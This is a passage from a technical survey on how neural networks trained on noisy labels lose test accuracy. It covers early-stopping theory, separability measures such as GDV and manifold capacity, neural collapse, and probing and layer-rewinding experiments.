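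Their proof depends on weight changes moving the network's predictions much more easily in some directions than in others, where a direction is a pattern of changes across all the predictions. They checked this on a CIFAR-10 network with about 270,000 weights, using 10,000 images of aeroplanes and cars, by measuring how strongly the weights could move the predictions in each direction. Only 10 to 20 directions had a strength above a tenth of the largest. Gradient descent moves quickly along those few directions and slowly along the thousands of others. In the clustered model, the correct labels lie along the fast directions and the label errors along the slow ones.

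### Fast and slow directions in numbers

For linear regression, this can be worked out exactly. *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares* (Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani, 2018) studies gradient flow, which is gradient descent with infinitely small steps. Time t equals the number of steps multiplied by the step size, so t = 4 corresponds to about 40 steps of size 0.1.

The covariance of the inputs splits them into separate directions. Each has an eigenvalue L, which is how much the inputs vary along it. In each direction the weight moves towards the value that fits the training data best, at a speed equal to L times the remaining gap. Starting from zero, it has covered a fraction

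1 − exp(−Lt)

of the way by time t. A direction with L = 1 is halfway there at t = 0.69, and one with L = 0.01 at t = 69.

Let w be the true weight in a direction, and let the labels carry random noise with variance σ². With n training examples, the part of the labels along this direction is √L·w + e, where √L·w is the signal and e is random error from the label noise, with mean zero and variance σ²/n. At time t the model has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−Lt) of that sum.

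What remains unfitted on the training set is exp(−Lt) × (√L·w + e). Squaring and averaging over the noise gives the direction's contribution to training error:

exp(−2Lt) × (Lw² + σ²/n).

For test error, subtract the true signal √L·w from the fitted part. That leaves −exp(−Lt) × √L·w, the signal not yet learned, plus (1 − exp(−Lt)) × e, the noise already learned. If test inputs vary in the same way as training inputs, the contribution to excess test error is

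exp(−2Lt) × Lw² + (1 − exp(−Lt))² × σ²/n.

"Excess" means the error against the true values. Test labels with their own noise would add σ² at every t. As t increases, the first term only falls and the second only rises.

Now take 100 examples and noise variance 1. One direction has L = 1 and true weight 1. The other 99 have L = 0.01 and true weight 0, so they contain no signal at all. At t = 0 the training error is 1 from the signal plus 100 × 0.01 from the noise, or 2.0, and the excess test error is the unlearned signal, 1.0. At t = 4 the training error is

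exp(−8) × 1.01 + 99 × exp(−0.08) × 0.01 = 0.0003 + 0.914 = 0.91,

and the excess test error is

exp(−8) + 0.01 × (1 − exp(−4))² + 99 × 0.01 × (1 − exp(−0.04))² = 0.0003 + 0.0096 + 0.0015 = 0.011.

As t goes to infinity, every exponential goes to zero, and so does the training error. The excess test error approaches 100 × 0.01 = 1.0, all of it from fitting noise.

| Time t | Training error | Excess test error | Distance of the weights from their start |
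|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.1 | 0.14 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.91 | 0.011 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 0.36 | 0.16 | 4.0 |
| 100 | 0.13 | 0.41 | 6.4 |
| ∞ | 0 | 1.0 | 10.0 |

The final model still contains the correct signal, but it is as far from the correct weights as the untrained model because it has added an accidental weight of typical size 1 in each of 99 directions where the correct weight is 0. These added weights are also why the model's weights move almost ten times as far after t = 4 as before. If the inputs are normally distributed and the task is only to predict the sign of the true value, the model's accuracy is about 99% at t = 4 and 75% at the end.

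How much early stopping can help depends on the gap between the eigenvalues. If all 100 directions had L = 1, the model would learn signal and noise at the same speed, and the lowest excess test error would be 0.5, at t = 0.69. If the signal were in a slow direction and the 99 empty directions were fast, the excess error would climb from 1.0 to about 1.9 before returning to 1.0, so stopping in between would be worse than not training or training to the end. This second case is a rough linear analogue of Liu and Lu's arithmetic networks.

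The effect is also milder in this example than with real data, where test inputs never vary exactly as the training inputs did. If the training inputs happen to vary too little in some direction, that direction has a small L and gets a large accidental weight. Test inputs that vary more in that direction then increase the error.

Ali and colleagues use the same formulas to show why early stopping acts as regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its data. Ridge regression regularises explicitly, with a penalty λ on large weights. At every time t, the error in the weights under gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge regression with λ = 1/t, whatever the inputs.

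Coeurdoux, Ferré and Bouchaud (2026), in *Random Matrix Theory of Early-Stopped Gradient Flow*, studied when the signal is visible in the weights. They trained a matrix of weights on data with one true direction plus noise, and looked for an eigenvalue of the (symmetrised) weight matrix that stood apart from those produced by noise. Half of the input directions were fast and half were slow, and in the main example their eigenvalues differed by the same factor of 100 as above. The signal strength needed for detection first fell, as the fast directions picked up the signal, and then rose, as the slow directions added noise. Based on this and supported by simulations, they conjecture that a weak signal never shows, a strong one stays visible once it has appeared, and one of intermediate strength shows only during a limited window before disappearing into the noise. They proved that the window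 closes when the directions are nearly equally fast.

In all of these linear models the features are fixed and only their weights change. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, analysed networks that also learn their features. Their data have many input dimensions, but the label depends on only one hidden direction, plus noise. They used an approximation from statistical physics that matched real two-layer networks well. With m hidden neurons and small initial weights, the network finds the hidden direction early, and training and test error fall together. Serious overfitting begins only at times of order m, so in these time units a wider network overfits later. Training error eventually reaches zero, and test error rises to the level of a method whose features don't depend on the data.

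In the last result, the network loses the direction it had found, unlike in the regression example, where the signal survives underneath the noise. Montanari and Urbani call this loss "feature unlearning".

### How wrong labels reach new images

A wrong label on one training image can cause a wrong prediction on a different image. In the regression example, noise in the training data affects test predictions because test inputs vary along the same 99 directions that absorbed the noise. For classification, the nearest-neighbour rule is the simplest illustration of how this happens.

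In a dataset with ten well-separated classes, redrawing each training label with probability 40%, uniformly from all ten classes, changes 36% of the labels. The one-nearest-neighbour rule gives an image the label of the most similar training image. For a test image, that training image almost certainly belongs to the right class, but its label is correct only 64% of the time, so the rule scores about 64% on the test set. It scores 100% on the training set because the image most similar to a training image is the image itself.

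By contrast, a vote among the 25 most similar images overrules the wrong labels. On average, 16 of the 25 carry the correct label, and each of the nine wrong labels appears about once. The chance that a wrong label gets as many votes as the correct one is below 0.02%. Test accuracy is therefore close to 100%, while training accuracy is about 64% because the vote disagrees with the wrong training labels.

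Reducing the number of neighbours in a nearest-neighbour classifier from 25 to one raises training accuracy from 64% to 100% and lowers test accuracy from nearly 100% to 64%. A network trained on noisy labels can change in much the same way between its epoch of peak test accuracy and its final epoch, as Baygorrea and Gomes's MNIST networks did.

Test errors can resemble the training label errors in which images they affect, as well as in how many. Nakkiran and Bansal (2020), in *Distributional Generalization*, relabelled CIFAR-10 as a two-class task, animals against objects, and then changed the label of 30% of the cats to "object". Cats are a tenth of the images, so only 3% of all labels were wrong. They trained a large image network until it made no errors on this training set. On the test set it classified roughly 30% of cats as objects and left the other animals largely unaffected, although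 no training label identified which animals were cats. Someone who saw only the loss of about three points in overall accuracy would miss the loss of thirty points on cats.

Nakkiran and Bansal found similar behaviour in decision trees and kernel methods, which predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. They conjecture that a classifier that exactly fits its training set reproduces the distribution of the training labels, errors included, instead of predicting the most likely label. They proved this only for the one-nearest-neighbour rule. They suggest that trained networks behave this way because they are also "local" in some suitable space, so a fitted label influences predictions for nearby points.

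Whether memorising a wrong label lowers test accuracy depends on how far the label's influence reaches beyond its own training image. A program that returned the stored label for any training image, and otherwise took a vote of the 25 nearest training images, would reach 100% accuracy on the training set, wrong labels included, and nearly 100% on new images. Networks have no such lookup table, but Boncoraglio and Zdeborová found kernels that come close enough to this behaviour that test error keeps falling until the kernels fit every training label.

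## Measuring how separable the held-out classes are at each epoch

When a network's test accuracy drops from 96% to 66%, its layers may have mixed up the classes of new images, or they may still keep the classes apart while the readout divides them badly. Accuracy can't distinguish these cases because it depends on both the layers and the readout. Separability measures don't use the readout. They score how easily a flat boundary could divide the classes in a layer's representation. Computing them on the same held-out images at the best and final epochs can show which layers changed.

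### Two classes in one dimension

Suppose that a layer produces a single number for each image. The numbers for cats and the numbers for dogs each follow a bell curve (a Gaussian distribution) with standard deviation s, and the centres of the two curves are a distance d apart. The best boundary lies halfway between the centres, and the share of images on the wrong side of it is

Φ(−d / 2s),

where Φ(z), the cumulative normal distribution, is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

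Suppose d = 4 and s = 1 at the best epoch. The boundary is then two standard deviations from each centre, and the error is 2.3%. If d has fallen to 3 and s has grown to 1.5 by the final epoch, the boundary is one standard deviation from each centre and the error is 15.9%. The shorter distance alone would have raised the error to 6.7%, and the wider spread alone to 9.1%.

Separability depends only on the ratio of the distance between class centres, d, to the spread, s. If training doubles every activation, d and s both double and the classes are as separable as before. Activations can grow during long training, so an increase in d indicates better separation only if d/s has also increased.

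### Setting up the comparison

The comparison needs two checkpoints, a fixed set of held-out images with correct labels, and every layer's activations for those images. As with accuracy, it is safest to pick the best epoch on the validation set and measure separability on the test set. Apicella and colleagues point out that different validation criteria can select different checkpoints, so a study should also state which criterion it used.

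Comparing separability between two epochs requires using the same images at both. *Deep Exploration of Epoch-wise Double Descent in Noisy Data* (2026) tracks, layer by layer, how similar the average activations of test images are to those of correctly and wrongly labelled training images. At each epoch, it averages separately over the test images that the network predicts correctly and those it predicts incorrectly. Images move between these groups during training, so a change in similarity can come from a change in membership rather than in the representation.

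Storing the activations can take a lot of space. The first layer of VGG-16, a standard 16-layer image network, turns a 32 × 32 colour image into 64 maps of the same size, or 65,536 numbers. For 10,000 test images, that takes 2.6 gigabytes at 32-bit precision for one layer of one checkpoint. Projecting the activations onto a few thousand random directions reduces the storage to a manageable size and roughly preserves the distances between images.

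The most literal measure of separability is the accuracy of a probe. *The Confusion is Real* (2026) fits linear classifiers to the four stages of a 50-layer network throughout training, and finds almost the same accuracy at the last two stages. Probing requires training a separate classifier for each layer and epoch measured. The measures below, apart from the direct version of manifold capacity, need no classifier.

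### Cheap measures and how they mislead

The simplest measures compare the spread within classes with the distance between class centres. In *Limitations of Neural Collapse for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*, Hui, Belkin and Nakkiran (2022) divide the average squared distance of images from their class centre by the average squared distance of the class centres from their overall mean. A smaller ratio means better separation. In the toy case the ratio is s² / (d/2)², which is 0.25 at the best epoch and 1 at the final epoch.

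Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, use a more selective version,

trace(W B⁺) / K,

where K is the number of classes, W is the covariance of the activations around their class centres, B is the covariance of the class centres around the overall mean, and B⁺ is the pseudo-inverse of B. Multiplying by B⁺ discards any spread in directions in which the class centres do not differ.

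The generalised discrimination value, or GDV, uses distances between pairs of images instead. Schilling, Metzner and colleagues (2018), in *How deep is deep enough*, first rescale each of a layer's D features by subtracting its mean, dividing by its standard deviation and halving the result. Then

GDV = (1/√D) × (mean distance within classes − mean distance between classes),

where every class, and every pair of classes, counts equally. The GDV is 0 when the labels are randomly shuffled and becomes more negative as the classes separate. In one of their examples, two clouds in the plane have centres 1.41 apart and a spread of 0.2, which gives −0.72. With a spread of 1, the value is −0.14. The formula for the toy case puts the errors of the best boundary at 0.02% and 24%.

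The table shows all three measures for the toy case. In the last column, the layer also produces 99 features with standard deviation 1 that contain no information about the class.

| Measure | Best epoch (d = 4, s = 1) | Final epoch (d = 3, s = 1.5) | Best epoch with 99 useless features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error of the best boundary | 2.3% | 15.9% | 2.3% |
| Hui and colleagues' ratio | 0.25 | 1.0 | 25 |
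| Papyan and colleagues' ratio | 0.125 | 0.5 | 0.125 |
| GDV | −0.64 | −0.34 | −0.006 |

The useless features don't make the best boundary any worse, but they make the first ratio a hundred times larger and bring the GDV almost to zero. Someone relying on either measure could mistake extra variation for a loss of separability. Papyan and colleagues' ratio doesn't have this problem, but it can become very large when the class centres barely differ in just one of the directions that B covers, even if most classes are far apart.

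Another weakness of the GDV is that linear maps can change it. Schilling and colleagues multiplied 10,000 artificial datasets by random matrices and found that the GDV changed by up to about 0.1 in either direction, when its average was only −0.115. A random square matrix is almost always invertible, and an invertible linear map doesn't change how well a flat boundary can separate the classes. A change of this size between two epochs may therefore not reflect any change in how separable the classes are.

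They also give −1 as the value for perfect separation with any number of classes, but this is correct only for two. The rescaling fixes the total spread of the points, so with K equally large classes the GDV can't fall below −√(K / (2(K − 1))), even if each class shrinks to a single point. This limit is −0.75 for ten classes and −0.71 for a hundred. GDVs can therefore be compared across epochs on the same data, but not directly between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

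The GDV of the last layer followed test accuracy closely in their 15-layer networks on three datasets, and it is quick to compute. It requires about 50 million pairwise distances per layer for ten thousand images, while the two variance ratios need only means and covariances.

In Schilling and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, training images had a lower GDV than test images in every layer, so values from training images can't be used in place of values from held-out ones.

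### Manifold capacity

Manifold capacity measures how many classes a representation can keep separable per feature. Each of P classes forms a cloud of points in N features. Each class is assigned at random to one of two sides, with all its points on the same side, and the test is whether a flat boundary can separate the sides. This is nearly always possible when there are few classes per feature and nearly always impossible when there are many. The capacity, α, is the value of P/N at which it is possible for half of the random assignments.

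Three properties of the clouds determine the capacity. All three depend on the anchor points, the parts of each cloud that fix where the separating boundary has to go.

- The radius R is the typical size of the cloud at its anchor points, relative to the length of the vector from the origin to the class centre.
- The dimension D is the effective number of directions in which the anchor points vary.
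- The centre correlation is the average absolute correlation between the centres of different classes.

Smaller values of all three give a higher capacity. If the clouds lie in random positions and R√D is above about 3, the capacity is close to

α = (1 + R²) / (1 + R²D).

With R = 1 and D = 20, α is 0.095, so 100 classes need about 1,050 features. With R = 1.5 and D = 30, α is 0.047 and the same classes need about 2,110.

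Capacity also has a minimum that depends on the number of images per class. A theorem by Thomas Cover (1965) implies that a flat boundary can separate up to about two randomly labelled points per feature. If there are 100 classes of 50 images and the images in a class have nothing in common, separating the 5,000 points takes about 2,500 features, so the capacity is 100/2,500 = 0.04. With 100 images per class the minimum would be 0.02, so capacities are comparable only when the number of images per class is the same.

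Measuring capacity directly means trying different numbers of features and fitting linear classifiers to many random assignments each time. The usual shortcut estimates it from the anchor points, using a theory from statistical physics that is exact only for very many classes and features. CIFAR-10, with ten classes, is far from that limit. In a controlled test, however, *Feature Learning beyond the Lazy-Rich Dichotomy* (2025) applied a recent version of the shortcut to artificial clouds in 1,000 features, with true dimensions from 2 to 10 and true radii from 0.8 to 2, and the estimates followed the true values.

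### Why mutual information doesn't work

Mutual information, the amount by which knowing a layer's activations reduces uncertainty about the class, doesn't measure how separable the classes are. Ehrlich, Schneider and colleagues (2022) explain why in *A Measure of the Complexity of Neural Representations*. Two different images almost never produce exactly the same activations, so the activations identify the image and therefore its label. In an ordinary network, the true mutual information with the label is the same in every layer, however mixed together the classes are. Earlier researchers got varying values by rounding the activations into bins, but these values at best measure how the points cluster.

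Ehrlich and colleagues instead trained networks whose activations can take only a few values, and calculated how many neurons one must observe together, on average, to obtain a piece of information about the label. This number fell during training on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and it differed between training and test images. The exact calculation splits the information into 7,579 terms for five neurons and more than 7.8 million for six, so larger layers need sampling or grouping.

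### What memorising wrong labels does to each layer

Stephenson and colleagues' experiment on CIFAR-100, with half of the training labels redrawn, gives the most direct comparison of a peak and a final epoch. They trained VGG-16 without weight decay until training accuracy passed 99% or 1,000 epochs had elapsed. They then measured the manifold capacity, radius, dimension and centre correlation of four groups of images at each layer.

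- Unpermuted images are training images that kept their correct labels.
- Permuted images are training images with redrawn labels, grouped by the redrawn label. About 1% of them kept their true label by chance.
- Restored images are the same images as the permuted ones, grouped by their true class.
- Test images are held-out images, grouped by their true class.

Every measurement used all 100 classes with 50 images each. The experimenters repeated each measurement with ten random seeds, which changed the initial weights and the redrawn labels. Their "best epoch" is the peak test epoch, the one with the highest test accuracy.

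At the peak test epoch, capacity rose with depth for the unpermuted, restored and test images, while radius and dimension fell. The restored and test classes did not differ significantly in any layer, so the network grouped wrongly labelled training images by what they depicted as well as it grouped images it had never seen. Capacity for the permuted classes stayed near the floor of 0.04 in every layer, so the network had not yet learned to group images by their wrong labels.

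At the final epoch, the early layers had hardly changed. From the second-last of the 13 convolutional layers onwards, the permuted classes had become much more separable, with a smaller radius and dimension. In the same layers, the restored classes had lost capacity compared with the peak epoch. A cat image labelled "dog" now lay among the dogs, so the cats as a group were harder to separate.

The test classes followed the same trend as the restored ones. They were about as separable as the unpermuted training classes through the first ten convolutional layers, and less separable after that. This loss matters more to a practitioner than the loss in the restored images, because training had pushed each restored image towards a wrong class but had never used the test images to update the weights.

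Measurements on training images with their training labels would have given the opposite impression, because the unpermuted classes stayed as separable as they had been at the peak and the permuted classes became more separable.

In three networks, the fraction of redrawn labels hardly affected the first layer's capacity for test images. Capacity dropped slightly in the middle layer at high fractions and fell considerably in the last layer as the fraction rose.

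ResNet-18, an 18-layer network with shortcut connections, behaved like VGG-16. Its test classes had almost the same geometry at the final epoch as at the peak, except in the last two layers that Stephenson and colleagues measured. The effect was weaker in AlexNet, an older and smaller network, where the test classes were already less separable in the last two layers than in the layers before them at the peak epoch. In a network with five hidden layers trained on artificial overlapping spheres, the test classes had almost no separability left at the final epoch.

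On Tiny ImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, the test classes were more separable than the training classes in many layers of ResNet-18 at the peak epoch. Stephenson and colleagues suspect that the test images are easier. The difference between training and test separability at one epoch therefore reflects both memorisation and differences between the image sets, which is a good reason to compare the same test images at two epochs.

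They also varied the width of ResNet-18 and trained each version on CIFAR-100 with 10% label noise. As the networks became wider, test accuracy at the final epoch rose, fell and rose again, a pattern called double descent. The dimension of the test classes moved the opposite way, while their radius and centre correlation each changed steadily in one direction. In networks of intermediate width, the test classes therefore became harder to separate because they varied in more directions. The toy case can't represent this change because it has only one feature.

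In a separate experiment, Stephenson and colleagues returned the weights of a late layer to their values at an earlier epoch, which also recovered most of the lost test accuracy. Their results are limited by the low learning rate and large batches they chose so that the same settings would work for every network, which reduced accuracy somewhat, and by their use of only random label errors on small images.

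### Other measurements under label noise

Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, found even less damage in the hidden layers of very wide networks. Their measure, which needs no labels, takes each image's nearest neighbour in one representation and ranks that neighbour by its distance from the image in another. The scaled average rank is near 0 if the first representation predicts which images are close together in the second, and near 1 if the two are unrelated.

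Umar and colleagues compared networks trained on clean and noisy labels, using 2,000 test images from MNIST or CIFAR-10. As the networks became wider, their last hidden layers predicted each other almost perfectly, but their class scores did not. A network's last hidden layer also predicted that network's class scores less well when the labels were noisier. In their convolutional network, this drop in prediction quality appeared only at the step from the last hidden layer to the scores.

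This fits Stephenson and colleagues' finding that damage is concentrated near the output, but it puts the damage later. The two studies measure different things. Umar and colleagues varied the width and looked only at trained networks, so their results don't show what changed between the best and final epochs. They also suggest that the hidden layers of very wide networks resemble random features, the activations of a layer whose weights never change. If so, two hidden layers can agree because neither has changed much from its random start.

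Umar and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the true MNIST labels was more accurate with random features than with features from a network trained on entirely random labels.

Nguyen, Levie and colleagues (2022), in *Memorization-Dilation*, measured how memorisation spreads out the test classes. They trained networks with nine hidden layers on pairs of classes from four image datasets, with 2.5% to 40% of the labels redrawn. They measured memorisation as the total distance between the features of training images with corrupted labels and the centre of the test images' features for their true class. They measured the spread with Papyan and colleagues' ratio, calculated on test images.

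The square root of that ratio rose almost linearly with memorisation, as long as memorisation was moderate. Label smoothing, which trains the network towards slightly less than full confidence in the given label, did not change this relationship. Networks trained with it memorised less, so their ratios were lower and they were nearly always more accurate on test images. These results compare networks at the end of training, so they show that more memorisation goes with more spread-out test classes, but not when the spread begins.

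### Clean labels and neural collapse

With correct labels, the training classes keep separating long after the network has classified all of them correctly. Papyan and colleagues called this neural collapse. In the last hidden layer, the images of each training class converge to a single point, the class centre. The centres end up equally far from their common mean, with equal angles between them. The readout weights align with the centres, so the network ends up assigning each image to the class with the nearest centre.

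They trained three kinds of network on seven image datasets for 300 or 350 epochs. They compared test accuracy at the final epoch with test accuracy at the first epoch that had practically no training errors, defined as 99.9% training accuracy, or 99.6% on ImageNet. Accuracy rose in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, and the median change over all 21 was a gain of 0.35 percentage points. The largest gain was 3.0 points, on STL-10, a small set of photographs. Accuracy fell in the other three, by 0.6 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.0 and 2.7 points on ImageNet.

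The gains in test accuracy that Papyan and colleagues report are weaker evidence for training to the end than they look. For each combination of network and dataset, they tried 10 or 25 learning rates and kept the one with the lowest test error at the last epoch, which favours the last epoch in the comparison. They measured the gains from the first epoch without training errors, but test accuracy may have peaked earlier or later than that. Several gains were also tiny. ResNet's accuracy on CIFAR-100 rose from 66.19% to 66.21%, a difference of two images out of 10,000.

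Hui and colleagues asked whether the held-out classes also collapse, and distinguished two versions of test collapse. In strong test collapse, every test image converges to the point for its correct class (strictly, its most probable class). In weak test collapse, every test image converges to one of K points, possibly the wrong one. The strong version is practically impossible because it would have to hold for a training set of any size, so even a network trained on ten images would contain a perfect classifier.

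In experiments on five image datasets, networks with several architectures trained until the training loss was close to zero. The training classes mostly collapsed, although some networks, such as VGG on CIFAR-10, kept noticeable variation. The test classes never collapsed, and ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 showed neither the strong nor the weak form of collapse on them.

When Hui and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on between 12,500 and 50,000 CIFAR-10 images, more training data made the test classes tighter and the training classes looser. Tightness on the training set was therefore a poor guide to tightness on new images. They caution that they trained for a finite time, and that variation within the training classes might reach zero for every sample size if training continued forever. This collapse can't be sufficient for good test accuracy, because earlier work cited by Nguyen and colleagues found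 it in networks trained on completely random labels.

Collapse can also make a checkpoint worse for a later task. Suppose a network learns only to tell animals from objects, and its features for all images collapse to two points. A classifier built on those points can name at most two of the ten original CIFAR-10 classes, so its accuracy can't exceed 20%. Hui and colleagues tested a milder case by training networks on two broad classes, saving checkpoints, and then training each checkpoint further on the finer classes. Checkpoints whose training classes had collapsed more reached lower accuracy on the new task. Someone who wants to reuse the features may therefore prefer an earlier checkpoint, even when test accuracy on the original task is flat or still rising.

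### Good test accuracy without collapse

*Flatness is Necessary, Neural Collapse is Not* (2025) suppressed neural collapse during training, and the networks still generalised. The paper argues that collapse often accompanies good test accuracy because it is one way to reach flat solutions, where small changes to the weights hardly change the loss. By this account, a network whose training classes haven't collapsed at its best epoch wouldn't necessarily benefit from further training.

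*Generalization in Neural Networks Through the Lens of Magnitude Potential* (2026) used the same idea to test a separate geometric measure, calculated from the network's class scores. One ResNet-18 trained normally on CIFAR-10 for 400 epochs, and another trained for 250 epochs with a penalty against collapse. The measure tracked generalisation in both. The runs also used different numbers of training images (50,000 and 40,000), so the experiment supports comparing epochs within each run more than comparing the two runs.

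## Testing whether the features or the final layer lost the information

Separability measures show where in a network the classes of held-out examples become harder to tell apart, but not whether changing that part would restore test accuracy. To test this, researchers take a network that has already memorised wrong labels and reset one layer's weights to their values from an earlier epoch, fit a probe to one layer and ignore the later layers, or replace the readout and keep all the other weights.

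A small example shows why success with one of these tests doesn't rule out a problem in the rest of the network. Suppose the last hidden layer produces two numbers for each image. On held-out images, the first number averages +1 for cats and −1 for dogs, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The second number helps the network fit mislabelled training images. On held-out images it averages 0 for both animals, with a standard deviation of 1, so it contains no information about the class. A readout that uses only the first number classifies 97.7% of held-out images correctly. A readout that adds twice the second number to the first classifies only 69% correctly, because the sum still averages ±1 but its standard deviation is √(0.5² + 2²) = 2.06.

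Changing either the readout or the features repairs this network, so the fault lies in their combination. Dropping the second number from the readout brings accuracy back to 97.7%. Restoring the features from an early epoch, when the second number had a standard deviation of only 0.1, brings it back to 97% with the bad readout unchanged. If training had instead moved the cat and dog averages to +0.3 and −0.3, no readout could exceed 73%, and only a change to the features would help.

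### Putting one layer back

Stephenson and colleagues took a VGG-16 network trained for 1,000 epochs on CIFAR-100 with some of the labels wrong, and reset one layer at a time to its weights from various earlier epochs. They left the other layers at their final weights and measured training and test accuracy after each reset. Earlier work had only reset layers to their initial weights.

Rewinding the last convolutional layer to its weights from an earlier epoch gave a network more than 90% as accurate on test images as the best early-stopped network. If the early-stopped network scored 40%, for example, the rewound one would score above 36%. The three fully connected layers after it, including the readout, kept their weights from epoch 1,000. They could therefore still classify most of the images that the early-stopped network got right, once they received features from the older weights.

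When the experimenters rewound an early layer to successively later epochs, by contrast, accuracy climbed steadily towards that of the final network and never exceeded it. The weights of early layers also took longer to settle than those of late layers, although other work had found that early representations settle first. Ketha and Ramaswamy say that the recovery in accuracy came from rewinding early layers, but the original experiment found it when rewinding late ones.

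Rewinding is more useful for diagnosing the failure than for fixing it. It requires weights saved at an earlier epoch, and anyone who has those can use the whole early checkpoint, which was more accurate than the rewound network. The 90% figure comes from a curve of test accuracy against the rewind epoch, so it reflects a favourable choice of epoch.

### A probe that learns from the same wrong labels

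When a network has memorised noisy training data, some of the labels available for training a probe are wrong. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio, who popularised linear probes, avoided probing networks that had fitted random labels because they expected the measurements to be meaningless. Ketha and Ramaswamy trained their probes on the same corrupted labels as the network, so better labels can't explain any accuracy the probes have beyond the network's.

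Their main probe, the minimum-angle subspace classifier (MASC), works on one layer at a time.

1. Pass every training image through the finished network. Record the layer's output vector together with the image's training label, right or wrong.
2. For each class, collect the vectors with that label and add the negative of each one, so that the cloud of points centres on zero.
3. Run principal components analysis on each cloud. This finds the perpendicular directions along which the points vary most. Keep enough directions to cover 99% of the variance. They span the class's subspace, a flat sheet through the origin.
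4. For a new image, project its output vector onto each class's subspace and measure the angle between the vector and its projection.
5. Predict the class with the smallest angle.

Suppose a layer has two features, with the horizontal axis as class A's subspace and the vertical axis as class B's. If an image's output is (3, 4), that output has length 5, and its projections onto the two subspaces have lengths 3 and 4. Its angles to A's and B's subspaces are 53° and 37°, so the probe predicts B.

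The example also shows that the smallest angle always goes with the longest projection. If p₁, …, p_k are perpendicular unit directions spanning a class's subspace, MASC gives that class the score

(x·p₁)² + … + (x·p_k)²

and predicts the class with the highest score. Ketha and Ramaswamy (2026), in *On the Dynamics & Transferability of Latent Generalization during Memorization*, use this to prove that MASC is a quadratic classifier, with curved boundaries. A readout can only draw flat ones. A high MASC accuracy therefore shows that the layer contains the information, but not that a better readout could use it.

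A probe can learn from labels that are mostly wrong partly because random labels largely cancel out in averages, as they do early in a network's training. If a layer's features don't depend on the wrong labels, at p = 80% the average vector of the images labelled 7 still lies a fifth of the way from the overall average towards the average of the real 7s. A classifier that relies on what a few thousand images have in common can therefore still find the classes. This explanation is weaker for layers where memorisation has moved mislabelled images towards their wrong class, and Ketha and Ramaswamy say that the reasons for MASC's success are still largely unclear.

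### What the probe found in memorised networks

The table compares the final network's accuracy on correctly labelled test images with that of MASC on the network's best layer. Each figure is a percentage averaged over three runs. The researchers switched off most measures against overfitting, which partly explains the low accuracies with clean labels.

| Network and dataset | Network, clean labels | p = 20%, network → probe | p = 40% | p = 60% | p = 80% |
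|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perceptron, MNIST | 97.9 | 87.4 → 96.9 | 73.3 → 96.5 | 54.2 → 94.8 | 32.1 → 83.4 |
| Convolutional, Fashion-MNIST | 90.7 | 77.7 → 83.6 | 61.4 → 81.9 | 43.3 → 80.0 | 25.6 → 73.9 |
| Convolutional, CIFAR-10 | 75.0 | 60.5 → 61.9 | 46.2 → 49.0 | 31.0 → 39.3 | 18.3 → 29.3 |
| AlexNet, CIFAR-100 | 36.8 | 28.4 → 38.0 | 20.5 → 31.4 | 9.6 → 15.9 | 3.4 → 5.0 |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 80.0 | 67.4 → 67.1 | 51.5 → 62.0 | 34.5 → 57.7 | 20.0 → 43.9 |

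The gap is most striking for the MNIST perceptron at p = 80%, where 72% of the training labels are wrong. The network classifies about a third of test images correctly (34% in the paper's text, 32.1% in its table), while the probe on its later layers classifies more than 80% correctly.

Ketha and Ramaswamy state many of their gains as percentages of the network's own accuracy, so the absolute accuracies matter. For example, the probe's 45% gain over AlexNet on CIFAR-100 at p = 80% is a rise in accuracy from 3.4% to 5.0%.

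They chose the best layer by its test accuracy, which slightly favours the probe. If nine layers were equally good, picking the highest of their scores on 10,000 test images would add at most about 0.7 points by luck, and less in practice because the layers tend to misclassify the same images. This could explain the smallest gain they report, 0.1 points for AlexNet on Tiny ImageNet, but not a gain of 50 points. In a separate experiment, they chose the layer using a fifth of the test images and scored the probe on the rest, and the probe still clearly beat the network on several datasets.

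Five other probes, including a vote of the five nearest neighbours and a classifier based on class averages, had test accuracies broadly similar to MASC's, and no probe was consistently best.

The result is weaker for mislabelled training images. At p = 40%, MASC on the perceptron's 512-unit layer predicted the true digit for over 90% of MNIST training images. A network that reproduced every corrupted label would score 64%, so this layer still grouped many mislabelled images by what they showed. Ketha and Ramaswamy list MASC's score of about 60% with AlexNet on CIFAR-100 as further evidence, but a probe that returned the training labels would do equally well, because about 60% of them were correct. On AlexNet's best layer, MASC corrected fewer than one in two hundred wrong training labels, although it was 11 points more accurate than the network on test images. A layer can thus memorise the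 training images' wrong labels and still separate new images fairly well.

*Reason to Rote* (2025) found something similar in language models that had memorised wrong answers to reasoning problems such as addition. It used linear probes and the "logit lens", which applies the model's final readout to the activations of earlier layers. Hidden layers still contained results related to the correct answer, even when the model reproduced the wrong one almost perfectly. The paper suggests that the model first computes the correct result and then turns it into the memorised answer in later layers. These tests used problems the models had trained on, so they provide little evidence about accuracy on new ones.

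### Untrained and early-stopped networks as baselines

A probe can outperform a memorised network even on untrained layers. Ketha and Ramaswamy also applied MASC to networks with random initial weights. These networks classify at chance level, but MASC on their layers was still more accurate than the trained, memorised network at most corruption degrees above 20%. Random layers roughly preserve which images resemble each other, so a probe can do about as well on them as on the pixels.

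In most cases MASC was more accurate on the best trained layer than on the best randomly initialised one, so training did add something. The exceptions include the MNIST perceptron at p = 80%. The probe's 83% accuracy on that network is the clearest evidence that the layers of a network that has memorised its training data still separate the classes. But the probe was more accurate before training, so this result is not evidence that the layers kept anything the network had learned.

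The same caution applies to probes fitted to the true labels, which Ketha and Ramaswamy also tried. One such MASC probe reached 95% test accuracy on an MNIST perceptron trained with entirely random labels (p = 100%). The network couldn't have learned the digits from those labels, so the information must have passed through from the images. Such a probe measures what someone with clean labels could do with the features.

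For a practitioner, the early-stopped network is the more useful comparison.

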